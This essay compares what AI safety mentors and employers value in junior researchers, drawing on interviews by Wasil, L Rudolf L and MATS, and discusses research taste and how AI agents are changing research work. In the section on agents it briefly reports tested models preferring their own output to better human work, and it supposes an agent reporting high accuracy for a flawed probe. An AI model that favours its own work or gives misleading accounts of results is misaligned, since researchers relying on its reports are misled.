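Mentors and employers still want junior researchers who explain their work clearly and need little supervision. But in interviews since Wasil's post, they have talked far more about research taste, which the mentors in his post rarely mentioned, and far less about happiness and endurance. This is partly because the interviews asked different people different questions. It is also because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of the work that junior researchers used to do.

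### What later interviewees wanted

L Rudolf L, whose 2024 essay links to Wasil's post, held structured interviews with three researchers, including Neel Nanda, and talked informally with several more. L Rudolf L wanted to learn what a bright, technically able person with plenty of initiative would still get wrong, either without noticing or without being able to fix it quickly. The essay settles on taste, communication, and "paranoia" about one's own results, the habit of looking for dull explanations before believing an exciting one. L Rudolf L almost left out paranoia because many researchers pick it up after one round of peer review.

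MATS has done two larger sets of interviews. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams (a forum username), Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, about the talent safety teams needed. They described three types of researcher. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

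Most organisations wanted Iterators. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators, because at that size they need someone to manage people and projects. Few wanted Connectors, since a small organisation usually forms around one person's idea and has little use for a second visionary. Asked about hiring another "big ideas" type, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good".

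In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they struggled to hire and what candidates lacked. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. MATS Research described taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

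Demand for Amplifiers was growing too. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting them was the "low hanging fruit" in building the field. He sees himself as something of an Amplifier, which may affect his view, but the 2024 interviews also showed a shortage. Wasil's mentors had treated communication and getting on with peers as habits that help a researcher, whereas these make up most of an Amplifier's job.

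| Quality | Wasil's mentors | Later interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's work | Some wanted shorter, clearer updates | Still wanted |
| Working without close supervision | The best scholars found help themselves | Still wanted, as senior staff are scarce |
| Machine-learning skill | Valued by some | Still wanted, but employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work |
| Models of AI safety | Important and hard to acquire | Most important for Connectors |
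| Research taste | Rarely mentioned | Central for L Rudolf L and MATS Research |
| Judging AI-written work | Not on the list | New in the 2025 interviews |
| Happiness and endurance | Often among the first things named | Seldom prominent, except in policy work |

Endurance still gets some mention. L Rudolf L included motivation among his lesser points, noting that graduate students are notorious for poor mental health and that working with other people helps. The 2025 interviewees said that successful policy candidates persist through frustrating processes and accept partial wins. But persistence is not among the main skills that technical employers found lacking.

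### Why the answers differ

Wasil asked mentors about scholars they had already supervised, so the mentors thought of people who had become discouraged in the fourth week. A hiring manager has to predict how someone will work for years, usually without having seen them on a bad day. Employers may care about endurance just as much but assume that anyone who has finished several projects has it.

The two sets of answers are compatible because L Rudolf L's question excluded most of the qualities on Wasil's list. Someone with plenty of initiative already emails strangers for help, and someone with technical ability can learn the machine learning. The remaining qualities take years to develop, and taste is the clearest example.

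The studies also interviewed different kinds of people. Wasil's seven interviewees had all taught in one programme, while the later groups included funders and policy staff, who read proposals and references but rarely see a researcher get stuck. MATS ran both of the larger studies and has an interest in the results. One conclusion of the 2026 report, for instance, is that fellowships like the one MATS runs play a crucial role in hiring.

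The rise of AI agents can't explain why taste came up in the first place. L Rudolf L put the project aside for about six months after the interviews, so at least some of them probably took place in 2023, the year of Wasil's post, when agents did very little research. Agents better explain the change between the two MATS studies, which had similar questions and broadly similar respondents. But that change is mostly a forecast about Connectors, and employers' forecasts have not been reliable. In 2024 their predictions about future needs did not consistently agree, and MATS Research has not formally checked how well the 2024 report held up.

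The shortage of supervisors has changed much less. In 2022 SERI treated mentors' time as its scarcest resource, and in 2025 employers still said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only those who needed little help. Since a hiring mistake is expensive, they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one complaint went, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Kidd attributed part of the success of MATS alumni to references from top researchers, though he also thought the alumni were very able.

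### What taste is and how people acquire it

L Rudolf L gives the example of getting stuck on the maths in a master's thesis. An hour with one supervisor, a PhD student, achieved more than several hours alone. Another supervisor, a professor, then took fifteen minutes to find something that worked. Experience had made the professor faster at the calculations, but a better sense of what to try next made the larger difference.

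Small differences of this kind compound over several steps. Suppose a proof takes four steps, and a researcher has to choose the right move at each one. Someone who chooses correctly 80% of the time completes the proof in 41% of attempts (0.8⁴), while someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time completes it in 13% (0.6⁴). The first researcher is only a third more likely to get each step right but about three times as likely to finish.

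Nanda looks for taste when he judges researchers, and he means more by it than choosing good projects. In advice he published in 2025, he includes deciding which odd results to pursue, designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, and seeing which finding matters most to other people. He describes taste as a mix of gut feeling, knowledge of the subject, a view of what the field needs, and enough conviction to continue after setbacks.

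He thinks taste is largely learned, though talent helps, and compares learning it to training a neural network. A beginner's intuitions are like an untrained network, and each research decision with a known outcome is a piece of training data. A researcher may learn within a day whether an experiment was well designed, but can wait months to find out whether the project was worth doing. Beginners' judgement about experiments should therefore improve sooner than their judgement about projects.

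Nanda suggests several ways to speed this up. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, a junior researcher can write down which answer they expect and why. If the mentor disagrees, the researcher can paraphrase the mentor's reasoning and ask what is missing. Researchers can also guess a paper's method and results before reading them, and review their failed decisions to see whether the cause was bad luck, poor execution or poor judgement.

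L Rudolf L estimates that a mentor's feedback can be about 7,000 times faster than an experiment. A large experiment might take a month, or 720 hours, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which makes the mentor 7,200 times faster per idea. This estimate favors mentors, because the 720 hours include nights and weekends, several experiments can run at once, and a mentor can be wrong about all ten ideas. Even a hundredfold difference, though, would help explain why one of Wasil's mentors saw no substitute for talking to mentors.

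Nanda's remarks on conviction also complicate the praise for perseverance. Conviction helps people get through the messy part of a project, but he finds that people usually become confident well before their intuitions are any good. He often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea and don't engage well with criticism. They tend to get over this after watching a few exciting ideas fail. Until it is time to drop an idea, such a person can look just like the relentless scholar whom Wasil's mentors admired.

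### Finding people who are nearly ready

If taste takes years to develop, a short programme has to find people who already have some. yams and colleagues wrote that most skills needed for useful work in the field take years to build, so MATS found it more reliable to choose applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. Even if the qualities on Wasil's list are malleable, the programme's ten weeks of research leave little time to change them.

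Connectors were the hardest to identify. The method with the most support was extended conversation with several experts, usually over weeks. Only a few interviewees thought that a measure of general intelligence would be enough to spot a promising connector, or that scores on the CodeSignal programming test would predict how well someone reasons about AI safety.

Wasil's mentors may have been too polite to mention intelligence. The 2024 interviewees had less reason to be tactful, because they were anonymous and talking about future hires, and most still didn't think an intelligence test would be enough to select recruits. But they could believe this and still require exceptional intelligence in everyone they hired.

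yams and colleagues considered Iterators much easier to recognise. Of two researchers who have spent equally long in academia, they would pick the one with substantially more papers of the same quality, and of two applicants with the same CodeSignal score, the one who finished sooner. The second rule looks doubtful now that MATS has found almost no relation between coding scores and mentors' ratings among the scholars it admitted.

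Employers have not agreed on a better test. Some of those interviewed in 2025 said a three-month project was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A month may be enough to see whether somebody fits into a team, but it is unlikely to show whether they choose good projects, given how long Nanda says feedback on that choice takes.

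### What AI agents change

Agents have improved a great deal since those interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time when watching training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code for running and serving models.

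These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and OpenAI warned that what researchers delegate may have changed between March and October. Researchers might have started handing over easier work, or harder work as they came to trust the agents more. The figures also count finished tasks whether or not they were worth doing.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Several of the models' weaknesses were largely failures of taste. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

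Their scores are rising fast, though. The best models averaged 65% in the results published in late October in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. The sample is very small, and the team called its findings tentative.

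Of Wasil's five qualities, machine-learning expertise changes the most. The 2025 interviewees said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than junior ones did. A senior engineer notices when the generated code is badly designed and tells the agent how to correct it. Junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite all of it. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who could direct AI systems and check the results.

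Lena, the invented scholar from earlier, spent two weeks on a probe that turned out to detect only phrases like "I think". An AI agent might have trained the probe in an afternoon and reported high accuracy. Lena would still have had to suspect that the accuracy was misleading, and she would have had less time with the data to notice a problem.

AI agents could make it harder for juniors to acquire the judgement employers want. Nanda advises beginners to start with coding, running experiments and analysing data, because the feedback is quick, and these tasks are much of the work that agents are taking over. On the other hand, someone with agents can test many more ideas in a month and see more of them fail, which is the experience he thinks builds taste. The effect on juniors' judgement probably depends on whether they predict and examine their results or just collect them.

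A strong understanding of AI safety becomes more useful when experiments are easy to run, because a researcher can run hundreds that have no bearing on any real danger. MATS Research recommended that researchers learn which dangers are plausible, which research agendas address them and the assumptions behind each agenda. An agent that reuses existing ideas can help with an agenda once someone has chosen it, but is less likely to notice that the agenda rests on a bad assumption.

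A resourceful junior researcher may now start by asking an AI system. Nanda recommends this as a way to find other explanations for a result with very little effort, and it can make emailing a stranger unnecessary. But a scholar who takes every question to an AI system will get to know fewer researchers, and employers want references from people who have worked with the candidate.

Communication probably matters more than before. Agents can give a scholar five times as many results to report, but the meeting with the mentor is still half an hour. The models Epoch tested were poor at picking out key findings, so the scholar still has to decide which result to discuss.

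The effect on endurance is harder to guess. Lena might lose two days to a failure instead of a fortnight, which would be easier to get over, but she could then have five failures in the time one used to take.
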